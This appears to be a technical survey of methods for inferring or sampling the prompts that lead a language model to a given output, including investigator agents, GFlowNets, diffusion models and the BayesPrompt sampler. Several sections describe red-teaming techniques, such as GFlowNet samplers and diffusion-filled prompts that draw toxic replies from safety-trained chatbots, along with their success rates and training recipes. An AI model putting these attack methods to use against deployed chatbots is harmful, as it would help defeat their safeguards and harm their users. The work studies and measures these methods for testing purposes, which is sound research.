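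VERA trains a new sampler for every behavior, so each sampler can be reused only to generate more prompts for the same behavior. Training stops as soon as one prompt succeeds, because the sampler degenerated when trained for longer. The sampler therefore ends up at an unknown point between the prior and the posterior. Lochab and colleagues found that its prompts overlapped less in wording than those from two methods that rewrite human-made templates, but a sampler that had barely moved from a broad prior would also do well on that measure.

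### Investigator agents

Li and colleagues train their samplers, which they call investigators, on pairs first and then on the targets themselves. In their most controlled experiment, both the target model and the investigator's starting point are Llama-3.1 8B before any training as an assistant.

In the supervised stage, the model continued a million 64-token passages from FineWeb, a collection of web text. The investigator was then fine-tuned to predict each passage from its continuation. Given new continuations, it wrote prompts about the right subject, but these often had a low probability of eliciting the continuations.

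The next stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons between two answers. The investigator generated five prompts for each of 25,000 continuations. Li and colleagues paired these prompts and marked the one with the higher elicitation probability in each pair as preferred. DPO raises the probability of the preferred prompts and lowers that of the others, with a weight β that limits how far the investigator moves from a reference model.

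In theory, DPO approximately maximizes the average of log p(y|x) minus β × KL(q ‖ reference). Li and colleagues write the reference as the prior, which would make this the variational objective with the weight β on both entropy and fluency. In their algorithm, however, the reference is the investigator as it was before the update, which has already learned to fit its prompts to the target, so the evidence from the target counts roughly twice. DPO also uses only which prompt won each comparison. A prompt that is slightly better than its rival is reinforced as strongly as one that is a million times better, and the loss keeps rewarding a wider gap between the two prompts' probabilities. Longer runs of DPO on other targets eventually made investigators write gibberish, which Li and colleagues attribute to training on prompts that had become too similar.

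### Collapse onto copying prompts

After DPO, some investigators mostly wrote prompts that contained the target, for example by putting "repeat after me" in front of it. This works because language models tend to repeat text from their prompt. For a passage about the red panda, the investigator's prompt contained most of the passage almost word for word. These prompts belong in the posterior, but a tester who sees only them does not learn which other prompts lead to the output.

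To find other strategies, Li and colleagues repeat the training and penalize prompts that earlier investigators would write. Each round starts again from the supervised model and uses the reward

log p(y|x) − λ × log p_mix(x|y),

where p_mix is the equal-weight mixture of the investigators from earlier rounds. When the mixture gives copying prompts a high probability, the next investigator loses reward for writing them. This is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a 1956 method that optimizes a function by repeatedly solving a simpler approximation and averaging the solutions.

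The second investigator put a table of facts at the start of the prompt, and the third wrote text that led naturally into the target. The table below gives the average log elicitation probability, the average for the best of several sampled prompts, and the entropy. The values are probably averages per token, since a 64-token prompt with a total entropy of 0.4 would hardly vary.

| Investigator | Average elicitation score | Best of several draws | Entropy |
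|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO alone) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO improved elicitation and cut the entropy by more than half. Round 2 had over six times the entropy of round 1, but its prompts elicited the targets less well than the supervised model's did. The elicitation score and entropy in the combined row are averages over the four rounds, so a typical prompt from the mixture is only slightly better than one from the supervised model. The mixture works best when the tester draws several prompts and keeps the best, probably because different strategies suit different targets. But keeping the best of many draws selects for strong prompts, which moves the result further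 from a posterior sample. In a longer run of nine rounds, most of the gains came in the first four.

### What the investigators aim at

Li and colleagues' full objective puts a weight β₁ on entropy and β₂ on fluency:

average over x drawn from q of [log p(y|x) + β₂ log p(x) − β₁ log q(x|y)].

Dividing by β₁ turns this into

average of [log(p(y|x)^(1/β₁) × p(x)^(β₂/β₁)) − log q(x|y)],

which has the same form as the variational objective. The same argument shows that the best q is proportional to p(y|x)^(1/β₁) × p(x)^(β₂/β₁). The experiment in the table used β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.1, so its ideal solution is proportional to

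p(y|x)^1.67 × p(x)^0.17.

This strongly tempered posterior gives the elicitation probability more weight than Bayes' rule does, and gives the prior about a sixth of its usual weight. For the prompts in their hallucination experiment, Li and colleagues used weights of 0.2 and 0.1, which give exponents of 5 and 0.5.

The weak prior makes copying much more attractive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a natural prompt has a prior of 10⁻³⁰ and an elicitation probability of 10⁻²⁰. A copying prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.1 but a prior of only 10⁻⁶⁰, because it contains the whole target. Under the true posterior, the natural prompt is more probable by eleven orders of magnitude. With an exponent of 1.67 on the elicitation probability and 0.17 on the prior, the copying prompt is favored by about 27 orders of magnitude.

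Tempering with these exponents also removes most of the protection against gibberish. Suppose that the umbrella example had 10¹⁵ gibberish strings, each with a prior of 10⁻³⁰. Together they would make up about 0.1% of the posterior, but tempering would raise their share to nearly 100%. The investigators' prompts were mostly readable anyway, so their readability must come largely from the pretrained starting point and the short training. Li and colleagues observe that starting from a pretrained model favors fluent text.

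Entropy alone doesn't show whether the strategies differ. In a test with short harmful sentences as targets, entropy rose from 0.107 in round 1 to 1.697 in round 4. But the examples that Li and colleagues print from all four rounds contain the target word for word and ask the model to repeat it, so only the wording around the target changed in them. The final DPO models in that test also had too little entropy to be useful as a penalty, so Li and colleagues used models from an earlier step instead. A model that has settled on a few exact prompts gives little probability to paraphrases of those prompts, so it hardly penalizes the paraphrases.

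For behaviors that a judge has to recognize, the method trains two investigators. One writes a reply that the judge would accept, and the other writes a prompt for that reply. If the first drew replies from their true distribution given the behavior, and the second drew prompts from the posterior for each reply, the prompts would be exact posterior samples for the behavior. Training a single investigator directly on the judge's score did not improve on the supervised stage, and both scored −1.13. The two-step version scored −0.70, slightly better than the original prompts at −0.77.

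### GFlowNets

Generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021, learn to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead maximizes average reward, which a model can do by returning the highest-reward prompt every time. Researchers have used GFlowNets to design molecules and biological sequences, where a varied set of good candidates is more useful than a single one.

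For a reward R(x), the trajectory balance loss of a prompt is

(log [Z × q(x) / R(x)])²,

where Z is a number that the training adjusts along with the model. If the loss is zero for every prompt, then q(x) = R(x)/Z everywhere. Because the probabilities in q sum to one, Z must be the sum of all the rewards. With the reward p(x) × p(y|x), that sum is p(y), and q is the posterior.

This loss has the same ideal solution as the variational objective, but researchers can compute it on any prompt, so training can use old samples, samples drawn at a higher temperature, or prompts written by people. Suppose a sampler in the umbrella example has collapsed, giving the copying prompt 99% of its probability and each ordinary question 10⁻⁹. With the correct Z, the loss is about 5 on the copying prompt and about 175 on an ordinary question. Training on a stored ordinary question therefore raises its probability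 sharply, whereas a sampler that learned only from its own draws would almost never see that question. Stored prompts help only if someone or something has already found them, so exploration is still a problem for rare targets.

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*, applied GFlowNets to language models to sample from posteriors. To show how this differs from reward maximization, they had a six-billion-parameter model generate random integers between 0 and 100. The pretrained model strongly preferred some numbers. Reinforcement learning taught it to avoid invalid answers but left those preferences in place, because every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet training reduced the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

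Hu and colleagues' infilling experiment is the closest to prompt inference. They took five-sentence stories, gave the model the first three sentences and the last, and trained it to write the fourth. The reward was the probability of the whole story under GPT-2 Large, which they had fine-tuned on stories of this kind. They note that "reverse generation", in which nothing comes before the gap, is a special case of infilling. If the missing text is a prompt and the ending is the target output, the distribution to be sampled is exactly the posterior over prompts under a single model.

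The GFlowNet was trained on 900 stories and tested on 100 new ones, with endings it had never seen. On BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to the sentence the human author wrote, the GFlowNet scored 0.184, supervised fine-tuning on the same stories 0.094 and plain prompting 0.081. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated them 3.4, 2.7 and 2.4. The GFlowNet's sentences fit the stories better, but these measures don't test whether it samples in the right proportions. The human sentence is one possible answer among many, and a sampler that always returned the most fitting sentence might score just as well.

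### Temperatures and a second training stage

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, trained GFlowNets to find prompts that make a chatbot write toxic text. Their reward is

R(x) = exp(average of log c(x, y) / β) × p(x)^(1/γ),

where c is a classifier's probability that the exchange is toxic, the average runs over the chatbot's replies, and p(x) comes from a pretrained language model. This is a tempered posterior with two temperatures, β and γ. It differs from the usual form in that it averages the logarithm of the classifier's score. If a prompt gets a score of 0.99 half the time and 0.0001 the other half, the average score is about 0.5, but the reward at β = 1 uses only about 0.01. The sampler therefore prefers prompts that work every time.

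Choosing the temperatures was difficult. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical prompts with nearly the same toxicity score. Two are clumsy, long-winded requests with log-probabilities of −83 and −88 under the language model, and the third is short and plain, with a log-probability of −26. At γ = 1, the plain prompt's prior is at least 10²⁴ times that of either of the others. Making β much smaller gives the toxicity score more weight, but the sampler may then find text that no person would write and that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic. If the fluency term dominates instead, the prompts are natural but harmless.

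GFlowNet training alone worked well on two older models without safety training. On safety-trained chatbots, successful prompts were so rare that the training signal was weak. With Gemma-2b as the target, only 12% of the sampler's prompts led to toxic replies.

Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They kept every prompt from the first stage that passed thresholds for toxicity and fluency, then fine-tuned the original pretrained model to imitate these prompts. With Gemma-2b, the success rate rose to 85%. With Llama-2-7b-chat, the first stage collected 9,021 prompts, and the final sampler succeeded 63% of the time. Its prompts had an average cosine distance of 0.68, a measure of how much their meanings differ, where 0 would mean no measured difference. The outcome also depended much less on β.

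The second stage trains the sampler to imitate the collected prompts, so it spreads probability over the whole collection and is less prone to collapse. But every prompt above the thresholds counts equally, whatever its reward, and the collection depends on which prompts the first stage happened to find. The final sampler therefore no longer aims at the reward distribution, and its frequencies aren't posterior probabilities. For a new chatbot, Lee and colleagues reuse the collection by scoring the stored prompts again, filtering them and repeating only the second stage.

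### Training without the normalizer

The Z in the trajectory balance loss is another estimate of the normalizer, and a poor estimate distorts the loss for every prompt. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, give an example from molecule design with 10¹⁰ possible molecules, where training failed to converge with a starting value of 0 and succeeded with 10. They remove Z by comparing prompts in pairs:

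(log [q(x₁)/q(x₂)] − log [R(x₁)/R(x₂)])².

Z cancels in the ratio, as the normalizer does in Metropolis–Hastings. Averaged over pairs that q draws, the loss equals twice the variance of log q(x) − log R(x). The loss is zero only if that difference is the same for every prompt, meaning q is proportional to R, so the ideal solution is unchanged. Comparing all the pairs in a batch takes almost no extra computation, because the model still processes each prompt only once. Kwon and colleagues also skip pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference is mostly noise from the chatbot's random replies.

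They drew 1,024 prompts and counted how many clearly different ones succeeded, grouping prompts with similar meanings. Their method found 134, compared with about 18 for a GFlowNet with the ordinary loss, and about 93% of the prompts succeeded for both. A separate experiment shows where the gain comes from. It compares the two losses under four ways of keeping prompts fluent:

| Fluency rule | Learned Z | Pairwise loss |
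|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply the reward by the prior | 14 | 20 |
| Reject prompts with a low total log-probability | 65 | 78 |
| Reject prompts whose least likely tokens are too improbable | 67 | 108 |

Without a fluency rule, both samplers ended up producing gibberish, because the toxicity classifier assigns scores of about 0.2 to 0.3 to meaningless text. The final fluency rule averages the log-probabilities of a prompt's few least likely tokens, so it detects a patch of gibberish without penalizing length. Skipping the near-equal pairs raised the figure from 108 to 121.

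With the ordinary loss, replacing the prior with a cutoff increased the count from 14 to 67, a larger gain than any change to the loss produced. The cutoff also changes the distribution by giving every prompt that passes the same prior, so a common question is no more likely than a strange but grammatical sentence that nobody would type. Kwon and colleagues want a wide range of successful attacks, and a flat prior suits that purpose, but the 134 prompts are not a sample of what users might write.

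### Filling in the prompt with a diffusion model

Ordinary language models write from left to right, which makes prompts hard to infer from replies. A diffusion language model starts with a fully masked text and fills in tokens over many steps, in any order. Training it to do this teaches it a joint distribution over whole texts, including a prompt together with its reply. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses LLaDA-MoE-7B, an open diffusion model that has not been trained as an assistant, to write prompts with no further training. The method puts 64 masked tokens in front of a fixed reply, and the model fills them in over 64 steps, with the reply restored at every step.

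The result approximates the joint probability of the prompt and reply divided by the probability of the reply, which is the posterior over prompts. This posterior belongs to the diffusion model, and so approximately to its training text, because the target model is not used to generate the prompts. Like a reverse model trained on web pages, it estimates what usually comes before the reply in written text.

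*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* argues that the two posteriors overlap enough for finding prompts that work. If a single sample succeeds on the target model with probability α, at least one of N independent samples succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ. With α = 0.001 and the main experiments' 2,000 samples per target, that is about 86%. The paper also proves a lower bound on α that depends on how far the diffusion and target models each are from a shared reference distribution. Safety training moves the target model away from that reference, so there are fewer successful prompts to find. The argument requires only that successful prompts turn up occasionally, and it doesn't establish their proportions.

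One remedy would be to weight each prompt by p(x) × p(y|x) divided by its probability under the diffusion model, but this probability is hard to compute because the model can fill in the same prompt in many different orders. The paper tries using the target model to steer the diffusion model, by generating several candidates at each step and keeping the one with the highest elicitation probability. This did no better than using the same computation to generate more unsteered samples.

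The main experiments fill in the tokens about which the diffusion model is most confident and always choose the most probable one, so they don't draw random samples from its posterior either. Prompts for the same reply presumably differ because the method randomly masks part of the reply at each step. Even so, the prompts had the lowest average similarity in meaning of all the attack methods compared, and about the same perplexity as prompts written by people. Random sampling at moderate temperatures worked about equally well.

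How well the method works depends on the diffusion model's training. Two other diffusion models were trained on about a ninth and a thirty-fourth as much text, and the less training text a model had, the less it succeeded on the most resistant chatbots. The model with the least text had also started out as an ordinary left-to-right model, which probably made it worse at inferring a prompt from its reply. Versions trained as assistants performed poorly, apparently because that training covers only predicting replies from prompts and weakens the model's ability to do the reverse.

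## Are sampled prompts more natural than optimized ones?

Sampling usually takes more care than searching for one prompt, but one reason to do it is that sampled prompts should read more like what a person would type. An argument from information theory supports this, and Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested it by comparing their BayesPrompt sampler with three optimizers.

### Why the most probable sequence is untypical

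Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and we flip it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is 11 million times less probable, at about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, so their total probability is 8%. Sequences with 50 to 70 heads have a total probability of about 97%, and in practice nobody will ever see 100 heads.

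Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, use this coin to explain the typical set, which is roughly the set of sequences we should expect to see. A sequence belongs to it if its information per symbol (its negative log-probability divided by its length) is close to the average for the process. For this coin the average is 0.97 bits per flip, or a probability of about 0.51 per flip. Every flip in the all-heads sequence has a probability of 0.6, so that sequence is outside the set. When sequences are long enough, the typical set holds nearly all of the probability.

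Language models can behave in the same way. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) drew 1,000 random translations of each test sentence from their translation models. For translation between English and Nepali or Sinhala, these draws covered less than 1% of the probability on average, so no small group of translations dominated. Eikema and Aziz also ran beam search, the usual approximation to finding the most probable output, which keeps several of the best partial texts at each step. The beam search translation appeared among the 1,000 draws for only 5–8% of these sentences, compared with just under half for English and German.

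Highly probable text also tends to read badly. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because predictable words carry little information, which makes the text dull. When they measured human writing with a language model, the information in each word tended to be close to the amount the model expected at that point. Language models also often give a phrase a higher probability each time it repeats, so a search for probable text can end in a loop.

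A typical text isn't necessarily a good one, though. Eikema and Aziz scored translations by METEOR, an automatic measure of similarity to a human translation. A single random draw averaged 22.4 and beam search 28.6. Drawing 30 translations and picking the one most similar to the others raised the average for sampling to 28.8.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) attributes bad modes, or bad most-probable outputs, partly to noise in the training data. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts, and a small fraction of the training examples contain one of ten faulty texts instead. Each good abstract has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If more than about 8 in 10³⁰ examples are faulty, a faulty text becomes the most probable output, even for a perfectly trained model, but sampling from that model will almost never produce it.

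Other kinds of noise harm sampling more. If writers misspell one word in ten at random, the most probable 100-word story has no misspellings, but one sampled from a perfect model has ten on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 has none.

### Does the argument carry over to prompts?

The posterior over prompts is probably at least as spread out as the distribution over translations. A source sentence determines most of its translation's meaning, while the answer "Roger Federer" leaves nearly everything about the question open. If so, the MAP prompt will rarely be sampled, and may be unlike most of the prompts that are. The effect is weaker for short prompts because there are fewer of them, though still many, since each token has many possible values.

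The typicality argument gives a reason to expect bland prompts from a perfect MAP search, but it doesn't explain pseudoprompts, the gibberish that optimizers return. A run of 100 heads from a coin biased toward heads is untypical because it is too probable. The equivalent prompt would be a stock question, or a question that stops after a few words. A string such as "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel" is untypical because it is far too improbable under the prior.

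Even the MAP prompt may be readable if its length is fixed. Yoshida and colleagues ran an exact search for the most probable outputs of several models. Without a length limit, the most probable reply of the original LLaMA-7B model was empty for 71% of instructions. When they fixed the length at 12 tokens or fewer for a translation model and a story model, the most probable texts were almost all fluent, provided the length left room for a full sentence. Nando Tezoh and colleagues' optimizers produced ten-token prompts, so the true MAP prompts of that length would probably have been readable too.

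Sampling gives natural prompts only if the distribution being sampled favors them. Under a flat prior, a typical ten-token prompt is gibberish. Kwon and colleagues trained GFlowNets, which are samplers, without a fluency rule, and these also produced gibberish. Under a prior learned from search queries, a typical prompt will have the faults of search queries, including bad spelling and missing punctuation.

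### BayesPrompt against three optimizers

Nando Tezoh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the training split of NQ-Open, a collection of short factual questions that people typed into Google. For each of 371 question–answer pairs from the test split, they took the answer as the target and searched for a prompt with their Metropolis–Hastings sampler and with three optimizers: GCG with the elicitation probability as its only objective, GCG with the log-prior added, and PEZ.

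The prompts were compared with the original human questions on fluency and on elicitation probability (called "confidence"). Comparing whole distributions suits the typicality argument, because a typical prompt should be about as fluent as a human question. A prompt far more fluent than nearly all human questions would also be atypical.

The optimizers started first from random tokens, and then from readable drafts generated by the reverse model. The sampler always started from such a draft. Nando Tezoh and colleagues present the results as graphs, which are described in words in the table.

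| Method | Start | Elicitation probability, compared with human questions | Fluency, compared with human questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Random tokens | Much higher | Far lower |
| GCG | Readable draft | Much higher | Improved, still far lower |
| PEZ | Random tokens | About the same | Far lower |
| PEZ | Readable draft | About the same | Improved, still far lower |
| GCG with log-prior | Random tokens | About the same | Almost no overlap |
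| GCG with log-prior | Readable draft | Lower | Large overlap, with a visible gap |
| Metropolis–Hastings | Readable draft | Slightly lower | Closest of all |
| Metropolis–Hastings | Random tokens | Not tested | Not tested |

The sampler's prompts are clearly more natural than those from optimizers that started from random tokens, and their elicitation probability is only slightly lower. The sampler also scores better than regularized GCG with a readable start on both measures, but Nando Tezoh and colleagues describe the two as broadly comparable.

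The table also shows that regularized GCG missed its optimum when it started from random tokens. Its prompts elicited the answers about as well as the human questions did but were much less fluent, so the human questions scored better on the objective GCG was maximizing. GCG could not have found the human questions longer than ten tokens, but shorter versions of them would presumably have scored better than its prompts too. Better optimization would therefore have made these prompts more natural. GCG did not have the opposite problem of optimizing so well that its prompts were too probable.

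The fluency comparison may slightly favor the sampler. Fluency here is the log-probability of the whole prompt, which falls with every added token, and the sampler could delete tokens while the optimizers had to use exactly ten. The prior also omits the probability that the prompt ends where it does, so it doesn't penalize a question that breaks off early. The effect is probably small, because most of the sampled prompts that Nando Tezoh and colleagues print are about as long as the human questions.

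### The judge's verdict

A chatbot on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, also judged the prompts. For each answer, it chose which of the four methods' prompts was most likely to elicit that answer naturally. The sampler's prompt won 329 of the 371 comparisons, against 23 for PEZ, 13 for plain GCG and 6 for regularized GCG. The chatbot also graded grammar from 0 to 1. The sampler's scores were concentrated between 0.9 and 1.0, while the optimizers' scores were spread widely around a peak at 0.4–0.5, with regularized GCG slightly ahead of the other two.

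These are the most striking numbers in the comparison, but they are weak evidence for sampling. The judge compared the sampler's prompt only with three near-gibberish strings from randomly started optimizers, and almost any readable question on roughly the right subject could have beaten those. The test left out the prompts from warm-started optimizers, the human questions and the reverse model's unedited drafts.

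The judge may also have known which method produced each prompt, because the grammar instructions list the four methods by name and the plausibility instructions ask for a winning percentage for each. The instructions count words shared with the target answer in a prompt's favor, which may explain PEZ's second place. Several of its garbled prompts contain part of the answer, such as "Sebastian" when the answer was Sebastian Vettel.

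### What the sampled prompts look like

Some of the sampled prompts could pass for search queries. For the answer "Roger Federer", the sampler returned "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", and the model did reply with his name. Others are made of readable words but make no sense. For the alliance that fought Germany in the First World War, the sampler returned "was the and fought in ww1 together too?", and for a video game set in a Soviet jungle, it returned "what of what world was set in what show?"

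Nando Tezoh and colleagues print 13 sampled prompts with the model's replies, and only two replies match the target. In one example, the target was 1962, the year listed for the Petrified Forest becoming a national park. The sampled prompt was a question about when a band's first song came out, and the model replied 1987. The printed prompts from the optimizers rarely produced the target either. Thirteen examples are too few to estimate a success rate, and the researchers don't explain how they picked them.

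A question on the wrong subject can still be a valid posterior sample. Suppose a small model answers "1962" to one in 200 questions about when something came out. There are so many of these questions that their combined posterior probability could easily exceed that of the few questions about the park, as happens with the thousand ordinary questions in the umbrella example. A tester who needs a prompt that reliably produces the target would therefore have to draw several samples and keep the best.

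The garbled questions are harder to defend, because the prior should give most of them a much lower probability than a well-formed question on the same subject. They may be drafts that the sampler never corrected, since it accepts only about 2% of its edits, or the fine-tuned model may give ungrammatical questions too much probability. The printed results don't show which explanation is right.

The comparison also uses only one prompt for each of the 371 answers, because Nando Tezoh and colleagues kept only the last state of each chain. They describe being able to sample a distribution of questions for one answer as an important advantage of their method. But the comparison can't show how varied the prompts for any one answer are, or whether that variety resembles what people would ask.

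### Is it the prior, the starting point or the sampling?

BayesPrompt differs from plain GCG in its prior, its readable starting point and its use of sampling, and any of these could make its prompts more natural. The table partly separates their effects. GCG stayed far from fluent with only a readable start, or with the prior and a random start, but came close to human fluency with both the prior and a readable start. These two therefore account for most of the improvement, and they seem to work mainly in combination. The prior does little to repair a garbled string, but it can keep a search that starts from a readable question from drifting into gibberish.

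Melamed and colleagues' evil-twin experiments on the seven-billion-parameter Vicuna model provide similar evidence without using a sampler. They ran GCG with a fluency penalty, starting from GPT-4's readable drafts, and the resulting prompts were closer to the original instruction than the drafts were for 81 of the 100 instructions. So a regularized search can improve on a readable draft without turning it into complete gibberish, though some of its prompts still look odd.

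A fluency penalty doesn't always help, though. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) searched for ten-token prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. The target is a feature rather than an output text, but the search is much the same. Three raters, one of them an author, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 to 5 by how clearly they showed the pattern that the feature responds to. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the scores, and stronger penalties hindered the search. These scores don't measure naturalness, because a prompt can show a pattern clearly without sounding natural.

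Cardoso and colleagues' method builds its starting prompts from tokens that are likely under the model, and adds most of the fluency penalty later in the search. It scored significantly higher than GCG with or without the penalty. This fits the idea that the starting point matters, but the method differs from GCG in several other ways. In a narrower test, they ran GCG from a model-written prompt and from random tokens, and the model-written start reached a higher activation in 62% of cases. This may somewhat overstate the advantage, because they chose these two starts for being the best and worst of six in an earlier experiment.

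BayesPrompt's printed examples suggest that the starting point had a large influence on the final prompts. For Sebastian Vettel, the sampler returned "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". With a readable start, PEZ returned the same words except that its question ended in "world?". Two unrelated methods are unlikely to arrive at that odd phrasing independently, so it probably comes from the reverse model's draft. Similarly, the sampler, PEZ and regularized GCG all begin their Federer prompts with "who won the world's". Nando Tezoh and colleagues write that the drafts are already fluent but less likely to elicit the answer. If so, the sampler mainly made readable questions fit their answers better, and much of the naturalness was already in the drafts.

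In a sense, BayesPrompt's natural prompts come from sampling, since the reverse model is itself a trained sampler, but the Metropolis–Hastings steps contribute much less. Much of the readability of prompts from the investigator models that Li and colleagues trained also seems to come from starting with a pretrained model.

Only the small gap between BayesPrompt and regularized GCG with a readable start could be due to the Metropolis–Hastings steps, and even that can't be credited to sampling alone. GCG picks replacement tokens by their gradients, whereas BayesPrompt draws them from a language model, which rarely proposes a stray piece of code or a word in another language. BayesPrompt can also insert and delete tokens. An optimizer with the same proposals and freedom over length might do just as well.

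Correct sampling can matter more than a readable starting text, which isn't always necessary. In an experiment on ordinary text, the corrected samplers of Du and colleagues started from random text and still matched the fluency of GPT-2's own text, at least for 20-token texts and a fairly easy target. The experiment compared these samplers with MuCoLa, a biased sampler, but not with an optimizer.

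Adding randomness to a search isn't enough to make the resulting text natural. *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (2022), which introduced MuCoLa, reports that in preliminary experiments most low-energy solutions were garbled unless the method kept moving the text back to real tokens. Samples drawn near those solutions would be garbled too.

No published study appears to compare a posterior sampler for prompts with a regularized, warm-started optimizer on a model larger than BayesPrompt's. Li and colleagues used a model eight times as large but measured elicitation and variety, not fluency. The benchmark by Xun and colleagues includes no prompt optimizer. Larger models could change the result in either direction. A better prior should separate natural questions from garbled ones more sharply, but an equally large reverse model should also write better drafts, leaving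 less for any later method to improve.

A modest extension of the BayesPrompt experiment would settle most of this. It would score the reverse model's drafts before any editing, start some chains from random tokens, and run a greedy version of the sampler that proposes the same edits but accepts only those that raise p(x) × p(y|x). If the drafts were already as fluent as the final samples, the reverse model would explain the fluency. If the greedy version's prompts were as natural as the sampler's, the prior and the proposals would explain the naturalness. We could credit sampling itself only if its prompts came closer to the whole distribution of human questions than the greedy version's did.

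## Do the samplers reach the posterior, and at what cost?

Fluent prompts are weak evidence that a sampler works, because reading them can't reveal the prompts it never produces. In the umbrella example, a sampler that always returned the apt question about rain would look excellent but miss two thirds of the posterior. A proper test needs either samples known to be exact or a quantity that a correct sampler must reproduce.

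PosteriorBench, a benchmark by Xun and colleagues, shows how misleading fluent text can be. In one task, a small model is asked to name some social networking tools, and the sampler has to produce the rare answers that mention ChatGPT, about 5 in 100,000. One genuine answer lists ChatGPT under a heading for AI tools. A sampler that uses little compute put an extra instruction before the request, and its printed answer opens by speaking as ChatGPT and then discusses social media. That answer reads well, and 83% of the sampler's answers mentioned ChatGPT, but a typical genuine answer was at least 80 million times less probable under this sampler than under the true posterior.

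### A benchmark with known answers

PosteriorBench fixes the prompt and samples the model's responses, so it tests prompt inference only indirectly. Its prior is the model's ordinary distribution over responses, and its likelihood is 1 if a response shows a given behavior and 0 if it doesn't. Sampling prompts that trigger a behavior is mathematically the same problem, with prompts in place of responses.

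Xun and colleagues paired 20 real user prompts with seven behaviors that a text pattern can detect: em dashes, Chinese characters, mentions of ChatGPT, mentions of goblins, profanity, phrases of the form "it's not X, it's Y", and a word repeated three times in a row. They labeled a billion responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, and those that show a behavior are exact posterior samples. From the 108 pairs with at least 500 such responses, they chose 21 tasks where the behavior's probability ranges from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. They held back 250 exact samples per task for scoring.

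Each method submits one sampler, which must both generate responses and compute the probability of any given response. This effectively rules out Markov chains, because nobody can add up all the routes a chain could take to a particular text. At least 10% of the sampler's responses must show the behavior. A sampler that fails this test gets the score of a dummy that always returns the same response.

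The scores are two KL divergences. The forward KL measures coverage. It averages over the exact samples and is large when the sampler gives them too little probability. Xun and colleagues cap each response's contribution at 50. The reverse KL measures realism. It averages over the sampler's own successful responses and is large when they are improbable under the true posterior.

The simplest training method collects exact samples by rejection sampling and fine-tunes the model on them. The other training methods, including GFlowNets and contrastive twist learning, learn from their own samples. The methods that use less compute don't train a model. They use an instruction that asks for the behavior, choose among many instructions written by another model, or add a fixed vector to the network's activations. Xun and colleagues measure compute in model runs, counting one run each for generating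 a response, scoring one, and computing a gradient on one.

After about 500,000 runs per task, five of the training methods had these average scores:

| Method | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Failed attempts out of 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on exact samples | 10.0 | 17.2 | 0 |
| GFlowNet | 13.5 | 20.5 | 10 |
| Contrastive twist learning | 18.6 | 19.2 | 6 |
| Generation with distributional control | 22.7 | 26.8 | 2 |
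| Distributional policy gradient | 36.4 | 68.1 | 19 |

None of the published training methods beat plain fine-tuning at the same budget. The only lead was the GFlowNet's in reverse KL at its largest budget, and it was within the margin of error. Distributional policy gradient was the best method in the infilling test by Zhao and colleagues, where it trained on exact samples. Here it had to draw its own samples, and it came last of the five. The failures were mostly on tasks with a probability below 10⁻⁴, where a method that learns from its own samples gets almost no useful ones.

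The methods without training use little compute, but they stopped improving at around 100,000 runs, while their divergences were still high. Fine-tuning matched them after about a million runs, when it had a median of 304 exact samples to train on. For rare behaviors, then, the most faithful method uses most of its runs for the rejection sampling that researchers wanted to avoid.

Xun and colleagues included a control that returns one of the stored exact samples at random. Its outputs are all true posterior samples, but it got the worst possible forward KL because none of the 250 held-back responses was among the stored ones. Fine-tuning scored better than this control on every task, so the fine-tuned model did more than memorize its training examples.

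On two behaviors that only a language model could judge, encouraging suicide and claiming to have a body, every method did worse than on the main tasks. For these behaviors, 3.4 million responses gave 696 and 2,860 training examples, and the fine-tuned models reached the 10% threshold only after they had overfitted. On models of 27 and 31 billion parameters, Xun and colleagues tested only the methods that need no training, and the divergences remained high.

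They acknowledge that simple patterns can't represent all behaviors and that KL is a coarse measure of how useful samples are. They also give samplers only a yes or no for each response and leave out methods that need a gradual score. This makes the benchmark harder than inferring a prompt for an exact string, where the elicitation probability shows whether a change helped long before the target appears. The benchmark's conditions are realistic for behaviors that a judge marks as present or absent.

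### Squeezing the normalizer between two bounds

Few researchers can label a billion texts for each problem. Zhao and colleagues' check uses the normalizer p(y) and needs far fewer exact samples.

Take the simplest case, in which a sampler q draws one prompt x and gives it the importance weight w = p(x) × p(y|x) / q(x). By Bayes' rule, w = p(y) × p(x|y) / q(x). Taking logarithms and averaging in two ways gives

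average of log w over prompts from q = log p(y) − KL(q ‖ posterior),

average of log w over exact posterior samples = log p(y) + KL(posterior ‖ q).

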